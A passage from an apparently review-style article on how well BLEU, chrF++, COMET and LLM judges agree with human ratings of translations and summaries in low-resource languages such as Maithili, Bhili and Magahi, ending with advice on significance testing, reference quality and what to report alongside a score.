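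Maithili is the only one of the four languages that XLM-R doesn't cover, and the only one where COMET did no better than BLEU. chrF++ scored 0.10 higher than either, though with 250 translations a gap of that size could be chance. Maithili is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, but the COMET model trained on extra ratings, including 1,000 for Hindi, still reached only 0.300 on Maithili. Changing the encoder raised that to 0.552, a gain far too large to be chance. The change made no difference in Punjabi, which XLM-R does cover. As in the African languages, the encoder's coverage mattered more than ratings from other languages.

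Singh, Sai and colleagues also made synthetic training data by inserting errors into correct translations in the four languages. Adding as many synthetic examples as there were real ratings helped COMET slightly, but adding more made it worse. A GPT-4 judge averaged 0.174, about the same as BLEU, and examples in Indian languages didn't improve it. Later models have done much better as judges of African languages, so this result is probably out of date.

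BLEU's correlations depend heavily on the software. The study lists four other versions of BLEU, with average correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. In Maithili, single-word BLEU had a correlation of −0.047, while TER, which also compares whole words, had 0.403. Two word-matching metrics should not differ that much on the same sentences, so the settings or the program probably caused the low correlations for these four versions.

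### Bhili

Bhili has about 13 million speakers in western and central India, and neither the main encoders nor Google Translate covers it. In *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT*, Singh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 110,000 sentences in Bhili, Hindi and English, then trained ten models to translate between them. For each direction, two bilingual experts marked errors in 250 translations by eight of the models.

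| Direction | Agreement between raters | chrF++, Pearson | chrF++, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi to Bhili | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Bhili to Hindi | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| English to Bhili | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Bhili to English | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The researchers compared chrF++ with spBLEU and report that chrF++ agreed better with the raters in all four directions. In their discussion, they also give slightly lower Pearson correlations (0.25, 0.36, 0.20 and 0.31) without naming the metric. If these belong to spBLEU, chrF++ led by only 0.02 to 0.09, which chance could explain in at least some directions. They didn't test a learned metric, so the study can't show whether one would have done better.

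Agreement between the metric and the raters was weakest for translation into Bhili, where a metric would be most useful. Noisy ratings don't explain this, because the raters agreed with each other slightly more on translations from Hindi into Bhili than on translations from Bhili into English. The researchers attribute it to serious errors in word choice, such as Gujarati words in place of Bhili ones. The last row of the table warrants caution because the English sentences are machine translations of the Hindi, so the metric compared one machine's wording with another's.

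Comparing the same models with chrF++ and spBLEU sometimes gave very different results. For Hindi into Bhili, the base version of mT5 and Llama-3-8B had similar spBLEU scores (11.7 and 10.8) but very different chrF++ scores (42.8 and 27.9). The average human score for each model would show which metric was right.

Competition organisers have not settled on chrF either. *Findings of the MMLoSo 2025 Shared Task on Machine Translation* (Cheema, Bedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest among 18 teams in Bhili, Mundari, Gondi and Santali, with a ranking weighted 60 percent to BLEU and 40 percent to chrF. If the organisers applied these weights to raw scores, the weights are misleading, because a metric with a wider spread of scores has more influence on the ranking. Among the trained models in the Bhili study, spBLEU ranged over about 10 points for Hindi into Bhili and chrF++ over about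 27. With a similar spread in the contest, chrF would have had nearly twice BLEU's influence on rankings into Bhili, despite its smaller weight.

### From translation to summaries

The studies above are all about translation. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, tested 29 metrics on both translations and summaries in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu. For each language, they took 150 BBC news articles with a published summary and 150 FLORES sentences with a human translation. Three systems summarised every article and three translated every sentence. Cohere's Command R+ and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did both tasks, and the third system was a different AI4Bharat model for each task.

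Two native speakers scored each output from 1 to 5. For translations they judged adequacy and fluency. For summaries they judged four things:

- **Faithfulness:** whether the summary contradicts the article or adds to it.
- **Focus:** whether it leaves out what is irrelevant.
- **Coverage:** whether it includes the main points.
- **Coherence:** whether the sentences follow from one another.

The researchers removed outputs on which the two speakers disagreed strongly, leaving 2,571 summaries and 2,604 translations. The table gives Pearson correlations with the average of the two speakers' scores.

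| Metric | Faithfulness | Focus | Coverage | Coherence | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to three words | 0.125 | 0.161 | 0.156 | 0.087 | 0.210 | 0.276 |
| BLEU, sacreBLEU program | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.013 | 0.138 | 0.192 |
| chrF++ | 0.205 | 0.230 | 0.239 | 0.116 | 0.201 | 0.269 |
| ROUGE, recall of word pairs | 0.258 | 0.248 | 0.279 | 0.141 | 0.189 | 0.246 |
| BLEURT | 0.175 | 0.201 | 0.223 | 0.163 | 0.291 | 0.362 |
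| COMET | 0.214 | 0.240 | 0.251 | 0.204 | 0.267 | 0.339 |
| xCOMET | −0.032 | −0.006 | −0.025 | −0.006 | 0.286 | 0.334 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.251 | 0.289 | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.311 | 0.379 |

The better version of BLEU matched chrF++ in translation but fell behind it in summaries. Its average correlation fell from 0.24 for the two translation scores to 0.13 for the four summary scores, while chrF++ fell only from 0.24 to 0.20 and ROUGE rose slightly. Standard sacreBLEU, the form of BLEU that most researchers report, averaged 0.06 for summaries, so its scores had almost no relation to what readers thought of the summaries.

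Length is a likely cause. The machine translations were on average within about 5 percent of the length of the references, but the summaries by GPT-4o mini, which readers rated best in all six languages, were 26 to 85 percent longer. BLEU is based on precision, so it would penalise these summaries for their extra length. If a summary contained the whole reference plus 60 percent more text, BLEU would fall to about 62, but chrF would fall only to 89 because it also counts recall, which would still be perfect.

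ROUGE's lead may come partly from the opposite bias, since a longer summary has more chances to match the reference. If the best system had written the shortest summaries, ROUGE recall might have done worse than BLEU. Kulkarni and colleagues also picked the best of 48 versions of ROUGE and the best of four versions of BLEU using the same ratings on which they report results. This makes both metrics look better than they are, probably ROUGE more so.

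No metric was good at judging summaries. The two speakers' faithfulness scores had an average correlation of about 0.66, so a perfect metric could have reached a correlation of almost 0.9 with the average of their scores. GPT-4.1, the best of the 29 metrics, reached 0.263. The LLM judges were given both the article and the reference summary, but they were barely ahead of ROUGE except on coherence. Learned metrics don't necessarily work on a new task either. xCOMET, a version of COMET that also marks errors, was among the better metrics for translation but had no correlation with the ratings of summaries.

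Kulkarni and colleagues stress the effect of outliers, which are outputs with human scores far from the rest. Removing them changed BLEU's correlations only slightly, from 0.210 to 0.189 with adequacy and from 0.156 to 0.163 with coverage. The largest change they report is a 79 percent rise for LASER, an embedding metric, but only from 0.048 to 0.086.

Most of the metrics ranked whole systems exactly as people did, and the researchers conclude that metrics are reliable for this purpose. The evidence is thin, because each task had only three systems. All the metrics scored the same three, so their agreement shows little more than success on one easy test. Even with so few systems to rank, sacreBLEU and ROUGE each put one of the three pairs of summarisers in the wrong order.

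The study also altered reference texts to see how the scores changed. Adding a negation lowered ROUGE scores noticeably in Tamil and Telugu but only slightly in the other four languages. A negation reverses the meaning, so a metric that barely falls has missed a serious error, though the researchers describe the small falls as robustness. BLEU was not part of this test, but the Turkish example showed that it can miss a negation too.

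### The case for keeping BLEU

So far, chrF++ has matched the ratings as well as BLEU or better. WMT's 2025 ratings for Bhojpuri are an exception, because BLEU ranked whole systems slightly better than chrF did. Kumar, Jyothi and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Evaluating Extremely Low-Resource Machine Translation*, argue that researchers should report both metrics, because some mistakes show up in BLEU but not in chrF++. They studied Magahi, Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, languages of northern and central India that are close to Hindi and share its script.

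Kumar and colleagues are mainly concerned about copying. A model asked to translate Hindi into Magahi may leave much of the Hindi unchanged. Many Hindi words differ from their Magahi counterparts only in the ending, so the copied text shares many letters with the reference and gets a fair chrF++ score but a low BLEU score. Kumar and colleagues say that hallucination (fluent text with invented content) and repetition also make the two scores diverge.

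The formulas show that the argument is sound for repetition. If a system produces a perfect 20-word translation and then repeats it, about half of its word sequences have no match left in the reference. BLEU falls to about 48, but chrF falls only to about 83 because recall is still perfect. If the system writes the sentence ten times, BLEU is below 10 and chrF is still about 36. Small models often get stuck in such loops, and BLEU is better for detecting them.

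Copying and hallucination are harder to settle, because a real translation also scores lower on BLEU than on chrF++. To study whether chrF++ ranks a copy above a better translation, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned three models, Aya-101, Airavata and mT5-Large, on 6,192 sentence pairs and scored their output on 1,012 FLORES sentences. They describe six ways BLEU and chrF++ can move together or apart, and illustrate each with a pair of outputs. The table shows two of these pairs, translated into English.

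| Meaning of the reference | Meaning of the output | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man trained as an obstetrician and began work at a hospital in Auckland | He trained as a "breastfeeding expert" and began work at a hospital in "Aaskel" | 23.1 | 45.9 |
| The same | He trained as a patient and began work at a hospital in "Aulakelet" | 12.6 | 44.9 |
| A place is cooler than its surroundings by day and warmer at night | It is comparatively cool by day and warm at night | 30.6 | 55.4 |
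| The same | It is better than its surroundings by day and less warm at night | 35.8 | 57.5 |

Kumar and colleagues present the obstetrician sentence as a hallucination that halves BLEU while chrF++ hardly changes. "Patient" is a bad error, but both outputs invent a profession and a city, and the drop in BLEU is smaller than it looks. By the approximation used for the Turkish example, a fall from 23.1 to 12.6 means the share of matching words fell from 56 to 44 percent, a difference of two or three words in a sentence of this length.

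Those words may not explain the difference in BLEU. The paper prints the outputs in Roman letters, but its scores were computed on the original script. Scored as printed, the output with "patient" gets a BLEU of about 30 and the other about 26, the reverse of the published order. Some difference that disappears in Roman letters must have lowered the score. One candidate is the word *me* ("in"), which occurs three times in each output and has an extra dot in Hindi spelling. If the "patient" output used the Hindi spelling and the reference did not, its BLEU would be about 14, close to the published 12.6. The low score would then be due to the dot rather than the hallucination. The outputs in the original script would show whether this is right.

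The other sentence counts against BLEU. The last output in the table says "less warm at night", the opposite of the reference, while the output with the lower score translates both halves correctly. Both metrics scored the wrong translation higher, BLEU by the larger margin. Kumar and colleagues describe that translation as more natural and attribute its BLEU score to better word matches.

Examples like these can illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is. The researchers chose them from a varied set of outputs that the models generated with random sampling, and they don't report how many outputs fit each pattern. They point to the scores for the full test set as evidence that the patterns are consistent, but several of those comparisons change more than one thing at a time:

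| Claimed pattern | Scores compared (chrF++ / BLEU) | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from the source | Magahi to Hindi: Aya-101 43.9 / 39.4, mT5-Large 44.8 / 29.4 | The model |
| Words that don't fit the context | English to Bhojpuri, Airavata 20.2 / 7.6; Hindi to Bhojpuri, Aya-101 27.7 / 6.8 | The model and the source language |
| Better word forms | Hindi to Magahi, mT5-Large 41.4 / 18.1; English to Magahi, Aya-101 43.3 / 35.8 | The model and the source language |
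| Better phrases, fewer shared letters | Hindi to Magahi, mT5-Large with less data 39.9 / 11.0; English to Magahi, mT5-Large 26.6 / 12.5 | The source language and the amount of training data |

The copying comparison is also doubtful because Kumar and colleagues say that the output "remains largely in Hindi", which is the language the models were supposed to write. A model that copied its source would have produced Magahi. They mention copying from Hindi into Magahi elsewhere, with a chrF++ of 41.4 and a BLEU of 18.1, but a gap of that size is ordinary. The English-to-German output in the sacreBLEU documentation has a wider one.

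Some of the other scores are hard to believe. For English into Chhattisgarhi, mT5-Large has a BLEU of 29.6 and a chrF++ of 24.3. Every matching word also adds its letters to chrF++, so BLEU should be well below chrF++, as it is in all the single-sentence examples. The two scores may have been computed on different versions of the text, or a tokeniser may have split the words into pieces before BLEU was computed.

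The fairest comparisons in the study are between models that differ only in their training data. In seven cases, Kumar and colleagues trained the same model for the same translation direction on 20 percent less data. BLEU was higher with the full data in all seven cases and chrF++ in six. The exception was Magahi into English, where the model with less data scored 1.3 points higher on chrF++ but 5.3 points lower on BLEU. If more data always produces better translations, BLEU was correct in one more case than chrF++, a slight advantage based on scores that may contain errors.

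The study shows that the two metrics can disagree about the same output, and a disagreement is a good reason to read the translations. Because nobody rated the translations, the study doesn't show which metric is right when they disagree. Ratings from the closest comparable language, Maithili, favour chrF++, but there the systems translated from English, so they had no Hindi source to copy.

The larger set of ratings by Sai and colleagues suggests that BLEU may add little to chrF++ in general. On average, BLEU had a correlation of 0.246 with the raters' scores, and chrF++ had 0.348. Given these figures, a higher BLEU score would indicate a better translation among outputs with the same chrF++ score only if the two metrics' correlation with each other were below 0.71 (0.246/0.348). It may well be higher, since Kulkarni and colleagues found that overlap metrics correlate highly with one another.

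A proper test would need speakers of Magahi, Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi to rate translations without seeing the scores, and to mark any that contain copied Hindi, repetition or invented content. The translations should come from the same source sentences and include many ordinary ones, so that researchers can count false alarms as well as errors caught. About 800 ratings per language would be enough to detect a correlation as weak as 0.1 between BLEU and the ratings, after controlling for chrF++. This would cost about $145 per language at the 18 cents per rating paid in the African study.

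Researchers can check the metrics without human raters by scoring the untouched Hindi source against the Magahi references, as if it were a translation. If the Hindi text gets a chrF++ close to 41, the score of mT5-Large, then chrF++ doesn't distinguish that model's output from plain copying. The Hindi text's BLEU score would show whether BLEU does.

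## How to read a BLEU score on a small test set

For most low-resource languages, nobody has compared BLEU with human ratings, so a reader has to rely on the published score alone. That score depends partly on how the scoring program combines results across sentences, how many sentences the test set contains and who wrote the references. All three matter more when the test set is small.

### Pooled or averaged

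BLEU pools its counts over the test set, so long sentences get more weight than short ones. Suppose a system matches 9 of 10 words in one sentence and 10 of 40 in another. Pooling gives 19/50, or 0.38. Averaging the two sentences' match rates, which weights the sentences equally, gives (0.90 + 0.25)/2, or 0.575.

BLEU can also be higher when computed over a whole test set than when averaged over its parts. *The TCG CREST -- RKMVERI Submission* (2025), an entry to an Indian AI competition, reports a BLEU of 20.9 for translations pooled over all its audio recordings, but 16.6 when it scores each recording separately and averages the results. A short recording may contain few matching four-word sequences, which lowers its score towards zero.

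Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, recommend that researchers stop pooling. They computed pooled, sentence-averaged and resampled versions of BLEU and chrF for 492 sets of system outputs in 147 language pairs from WMT's 2023 data. For the resampled score, they averaged the pooled scores of 1,000 random samples from a test set, each containing 1,000 sentences drawn with repeats allowed.

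They then correlated the scores of whole systems with human ratings. Three language pairs had MQM ratings (English to German, Hebrew to English and Chinese to English), and eight had direct assessments. The table gives average Pearson correlations.

| Metric | MQM ratings | Direct assessments |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, pooled | 0.425 | −0.006 |
| BLEU, resampled | 0.762 | 0.456 |
| BLEU, averaged | 0.776 | 0.729 |
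| chrF, pooled | 0.392 | 0.285 |
| chrF, resampled | 0.804 | 0.793 |
| chrF, averaged | 0.806 | 0.802 |
| BERTScore | 0.855 | 0.821 |

The resampled scores give reason to doubt the very large apparent gain from averaging. Each draw randomly resamples the same test set, so the average over 1,000 draws should nearly equal the pooled score. But resampled BLEU correlated at only 0.53 with pooled BLEU, and at 0.95 with averaged BLEU. Cavalin and colleagues also found that pooling a whole test set was hardly more reliable than scoring a single sentence.

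A programming error could produce this pattern. sacreBLEU takes one list of references per translator. If it receives one list per sentence, it can treat every reference in the test set as an alternative for the first sentence and ignore the other sentences. Resampling would then put a different sentence first each time, so the result would resemble an average over sentences. Confirming this would require checking the code, but WMT's own results also suggest that something went wrong. For the same three language pairs, the organisers' pooled BLEU correlated with the MQM ratings at 0.917, 0.769 and 0.734. The average of these is 0.807, slightly higher than the 0.776 for averaged BLEU. The study is therefore not a good reason to change the method, and it did not test any low-resource language separately against human ratings.

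Averaging sentence scores also makes the smoothing rule matter much more. Suppose a ten-word output matches its ten-word reference on five words and two word pairs, but on nothing longer. Without smoothing, it scores 0. The exponential rule, sacreBLEU's default, gives 12.5. Another common rule, which adds one to both the match count and the total for every length above one word, gives 21.4. In a pooled test set, other sentences usually supply some longer matches, so the rules give nearly the same score. If half the sentences in an averaged test set looked like this one, switching between the two rules would change the average by more than four points.

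Very short sentences also cause a problem. They score zero if the program makes no allowance for their length, and averaging includes those zeros. This would matter for test sets like the Nahuatl grammar exercises.

The choice between averaging by segment and by document also affects human ratings. *In the Blind* (2026) describes pseudo-references, which are texts built to stand in for human translations. Raters scored them from 0 to 100 alongside 44 systems. The pseudo-references scored 75.8 and came thirteenth when ratings were averaged over segments, but scored 67.4 and came twentieth when ratings were averaged within each document first. They did worse on documents with video or screenshots. By the published averages, such documents supplied about 45 percent of the segments but 86 percent of the documents, so averaging by document gave them almost twice the weight.

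### How large a gap has to be

Suppose two systems score 14.2 and 15.0 on the same 500 sentences. Paired bootstrap resampling estimates whether the gap of 0.8 could be due to the choice of sentences. A program draws 500 sentences from the test set at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It scores both systems on that draw and records the gap, then repeats this about 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the gaps form a confidence interval. If the interval does not include zero, the difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

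WMT's organisers used this test on every pair of systems to estimate how large a gap must be to have an 80 percent chance of being significant. In 2024 it was between 0.89 and 0.97 BLEU for the three language pairs they studied, well above the 0.5 that many researchers treat as enough. *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022) had reported that every BLEU gap above 0.9 and every chrF gap above 0.6 in that year's competition was significant. The competition included two very low-resource languages, Livonian and Yakut.

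A significant gap in BLEU would probably persist with other sentences of the same kind, but people might not notice it. The organisers therefore repeated the analysis with human ratings to find the gap at which the raters' scores had an 80 percent chance of differing significantly.

| Language pair | BLEU gap, significant on the metric | BLEU gap, significant to raters | chrF gap, significant on the metric | chrF gap, significant to raters |
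|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2023 | 1.1 | 11 | 0.99 | 2.8 |
| Hebrew to English, 2023 | 0.79 | 3.5 | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 0.58 | 2.2 | 0.48 | 2.6 |
| English to German, 2024 | 0.97 | 5.4 | 0.83 | 3.0 |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | 0.93 | 11 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Japanese to Chinese, 2024 | 0.89 | 1.4 | 0.89 | 3.5 |

The BLEU gap that corresponds to a difference in human judgments ranges from 1.4 to 11 points, and for English to German it halved in a year. The corresponding chrF gap stays between 2.1 and 3.5 points. Each figure is based on the systems from a single competition, so none is precise, but a chrF gap of about three points is easier to interpret than any particular BLEU gap.

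On a small test set, the gap between two systems' BLEU scores must be larger to be statistically significant, because random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of sentences. In the 2023 test sets, the gap needed was 0.79 BLEU for Hebrew, with 1,910 sentences, and 0.58 for Chinese, with 1,976. With 200 similar sentences, the gap needed would be roughly 1.8 to 2.4 BLEU, and with 50 it would be 3.6 to 4.9. These figures are only rough guides for a low-resource language. When both systems score below 5 BLEU, the scores may vary less, and a smaller gap could be significant. Running the bootstrap on the systems' actual outputs is quick and replaces these estimates with a direct test.

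*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) studies which score differences people notice, using a much larger collection of 6,530 system pairs in 94 languages. Most of the systems were built before large language models came to dominate translation. The paper measures how often raters preferred the higher-scoring system, whether or not their preference was statistically significant.

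| Agreement with raters | BLEU gap | chrF gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 |
| 90% | never reached | 3.05 |

These averages combine two kinds of comparison with very different results. When one system was an improved version of the other, raters agreed with a 2 BLEU gain about 90 percent of the time. When different teams had built the two systems, raters agreed with the same gap only about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use BLEU, spBLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems, which supports the advice Callison-Burch and colleagues gave in 2006. The three lower systems in the Irish WebNLG results came from different teams, so their BLEU order is almost no evidence of which one readers would prefer.

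Testing for significance still helps. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) found that BLEU agreed with the raters on the better system in 74.6 percent of pairs, which rose to 83.4 percent after the researchers dropped pairs with no significant BLEU difference. In 203 pairs, though, raters significantly preferred the system with the lower BLEU score. The median BLEU gap in those pairs was 1.3 points. Even gaps of 3 to 5 points were unreliable in *Tangled up in BLEU*. In about a quarter of such pairs, raters either showed no significant preference or significantly preferred the lower-scoring system.

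A larger test set does not solve this problem, because with enough sentences, a gap too small for anyone to notice becomes statistically significant. Kocmi and colleagues used a learned metric to score the same pairs of systems on growing samples of sentences. The p-value kept falling as the samples grew, while the average gap stayed about the same, although it varied a lot between samples of fewer than 500 sentences.

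None of these studies reports separately how large a difference in BLEU must be for people to notice it in low-resource languages. Kocmi and colleagues had too little data to study individual language pairs, or to test whether a rise from 20 to 21 BLEU means the same as one from 60 to 61. A paper on a very low-resource language might report a rise from 2 to 3, which is even further from what they measured.

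### The references

Translators often keep the order and phrasing of the source sentence. A system that does the same will match their references more often than one whose output is more natural. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested how much this matters on the 1,997 sentences of WMT's 2019 English-German test set. They commissioned a second professional translation, then asked linguists to paraphrase both translations, changing the words and sentence structure as much as possible.

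For the 22 systems in the competition, BLEU's Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.72 with the original references, 0.76 with the second translation, and 0.79 with paraphrases of the original. Raters had judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the original (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100). With the original references, the winning system's most frequent four-token match was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. With the paraphrases, the most frequent matches were phrases with more content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

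Freitag and colleagues also scored three systems whose BLEU scores were known to misrepresent their quality. One was trained only on translated sentence pairs. The other two also used ordinary German text, which made their output more natural.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, original references | BLEU, paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
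| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

BLEU ranked the worst system first when it used the original references. The paraphrased references put all three systems in the right order, but with gaps of only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The result for the 22 systems is more convincing because the paraphrases also raised BLEU's correlation on the 2018 data, from 0.75 to 0.91.

Paraphrased references are poorly suited to scoring weak systems. They lowered the top systems' BLEU scores from about 44 to about 15. A low-resource system's score of 5 would drop below 2 if it fell by the same proportion, leaving very few matches to count.

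Using several references at once did not help in this experiment. BLEU with both professional translations had a correlation of 0.75, between the results for each one alone, and adding the two paraphrases did not change it. Using only the better-rated of the two translations for each sentence raised the correlation slightly, to 0.78. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) argues that a single reference can make evaluation unreliable because many different texts would be correct. Both findings can be true, since two translators working in the same style may add few new phrasings. A second reference might help more in Turkish or Bavarian, where the second translator could use another permitted ending or spelling, but the German experiment cannot show this.

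References can also contain mistakes. *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) examined four of the more than 200 languages in FLORES+, the successor to FLORES-101: Asante Twi, Japanese, South Azerbaijani and Jinghpaw, spoken in northern Myanmar. One native speaker per language checked the first 50 sentences of the development set.

| Language | Sentences with no error | Sentences with a critical error | Edits needed per 100 words |
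|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 3 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 26 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 76 |

Each language had only one checker, so some of these errors may be matters of taste. In South Azerbaijani, most of the errors were in spelling, especially a missing invisible character that separates two letters. BLEU would still count a correct spelling as wrong if the reference misspelled it. The Jinghpaw errors were more serious. In one reference, police told people "to organize the houses that blocked the way", but the English was about balancing the right to protest with the traffic. Some sentences were hard to translate because Jinghpaw has no established word for a "pit stop" and no native word for spring.

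Much of the research on African and Indian languages, including the AfriMTE ratings, used test sentences from FLORES. No metric's scores matched the AfriMTE ratings well for Twi, and faulty reference translations may be one reason.

Taguchi and colleagues then trained translation models for Jinghpaw by training Meta's NLLB further on about 38,000 sentences from recorded Jinghpaw narratives. The table gives the larger model's BLEU and chrF++ scores for English into Jinghpaw.

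| Test set | Sentences | NLLB as released | After training on narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 1,011 | 11.0 / 36.0 | 2.3 / 24.1 |
| Narratives | 743 | 4.2 / 25.9 | 12.2 / 35.0 |
| Dialogues | 222 | 17.0 / 43.0 | 24.4 / 48.2 |

The model with extra training scores lower on FLORES+ but higher on the narratives and dialogues, on both BLEU and chrF++. A team that tested only on FLORES+ would have concluded that the extra training ruined the model. The gain on narratives is unsurprising, since the training text came from the same collection, but the model also improved on the dialogues, which came from a separate textbook.

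Bad references probably don't explain the whole drop. For translation from Jinghpaw into English, the FLORES+ reference is the original English sentence, and the score still fell from 14.0 to 5.5. The faulty Jinghpaw was the input here and could also have lowered the score, but a model trained on folktales would translate news poorly anyway. The subject matter of a test set can therefore decide a comparison even if every reference is correct.

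Taguchi and colleagues also argue that systems can raise their scores on FLORES+ by copying names. They built outputs from the names in each English sentence followed by the word "dummy" repeated 50 times, and report an average BLEU of 0.29. This must be on the 0 to 100 scale, because a score of 29 would be impossible with so much padding. The score is close to zero, so this test gives little reason to worry about copied names. But the padding lowers precision, so the test cannot show how much correctly copied names add to the score of a real translation.

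### What to report with the score

Most papers leave out information a reader needs to interpret a BLEU score. Cavalin and colleagues checked 345 translation papers from two major conferences between 2020 and 2023. BLEU appeared in 341 of them, but only 10 stated how they combined the sentences into a single score.

The signature that sacreBLEU prints supplies many of the missing details. *Corpus Augmentation for Sign Language Translation via LLM-Guided Video Stitching* (2026) gives this one:

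`nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.6.0`

The signature shows that there was one reference per sentence, that capital letters mattered and that the program made no allowance for sentences shorter than four words. It also lists the tokeniser (13a), the smoothing rule (exponential) and the software version. But it does not record what was done to the text before scoring. In that paper, the researchers followed a convention of adding a full stop to every output and every reference, which gives each sentence at least one matching token. A signature also would not have shown the mismatched accents that lowered one team's Bribri score by 5.5 chrF++ points.

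For a low-resource language, a useful report would state:

- the full signature, whether the score is pooled or averaged, and any changes to the text before scoring, including Unicode conversion;
- the number of test sentences, their source and subject matter, and whether any also occur in the training data;
- the number of references, who wrote them and from which language, and whether the translators started from machine output;
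- a 95 percent confidence interval for each score and for the gap between systems;
- chrF or chrF++ beside BLEU, with its own signature;
- human ratings for a small sample of outputs.

References made by machine translation favour systems that translate in a similar way. Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) found in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* that training a metric on human ratings made it more robust to such references. BLEU isn't trained, so a reader needs to know where the references came from.

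Finding out which of two systems is better can take relatively few human ratings. Raters can see both translations of a sentence, in random order and without the systems' names, and choose the better one. With 100 clear choices, a split of 61 to 39 or wider is statistically significant. With 200, the split needs to be at least 115 to 85. If each choice cost as much as two of the 18-cent ratings in the African study, 200 choices would cost $72. Each translation direction should be rated separately, because BLEU can be more reliable in one than in the other. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, BLEU's agreement with raters was near chance for translation into Esperanto but moderate in the other direction.

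Publishing a system's outputs is easy and lets others fill in most of what a paper leaves out. Anyone with the outputs and references can recompute BLEU with different settings, add chrF, use the bootstrap to test the difference from a new system, or apply a learned metric developed after the paper came out.
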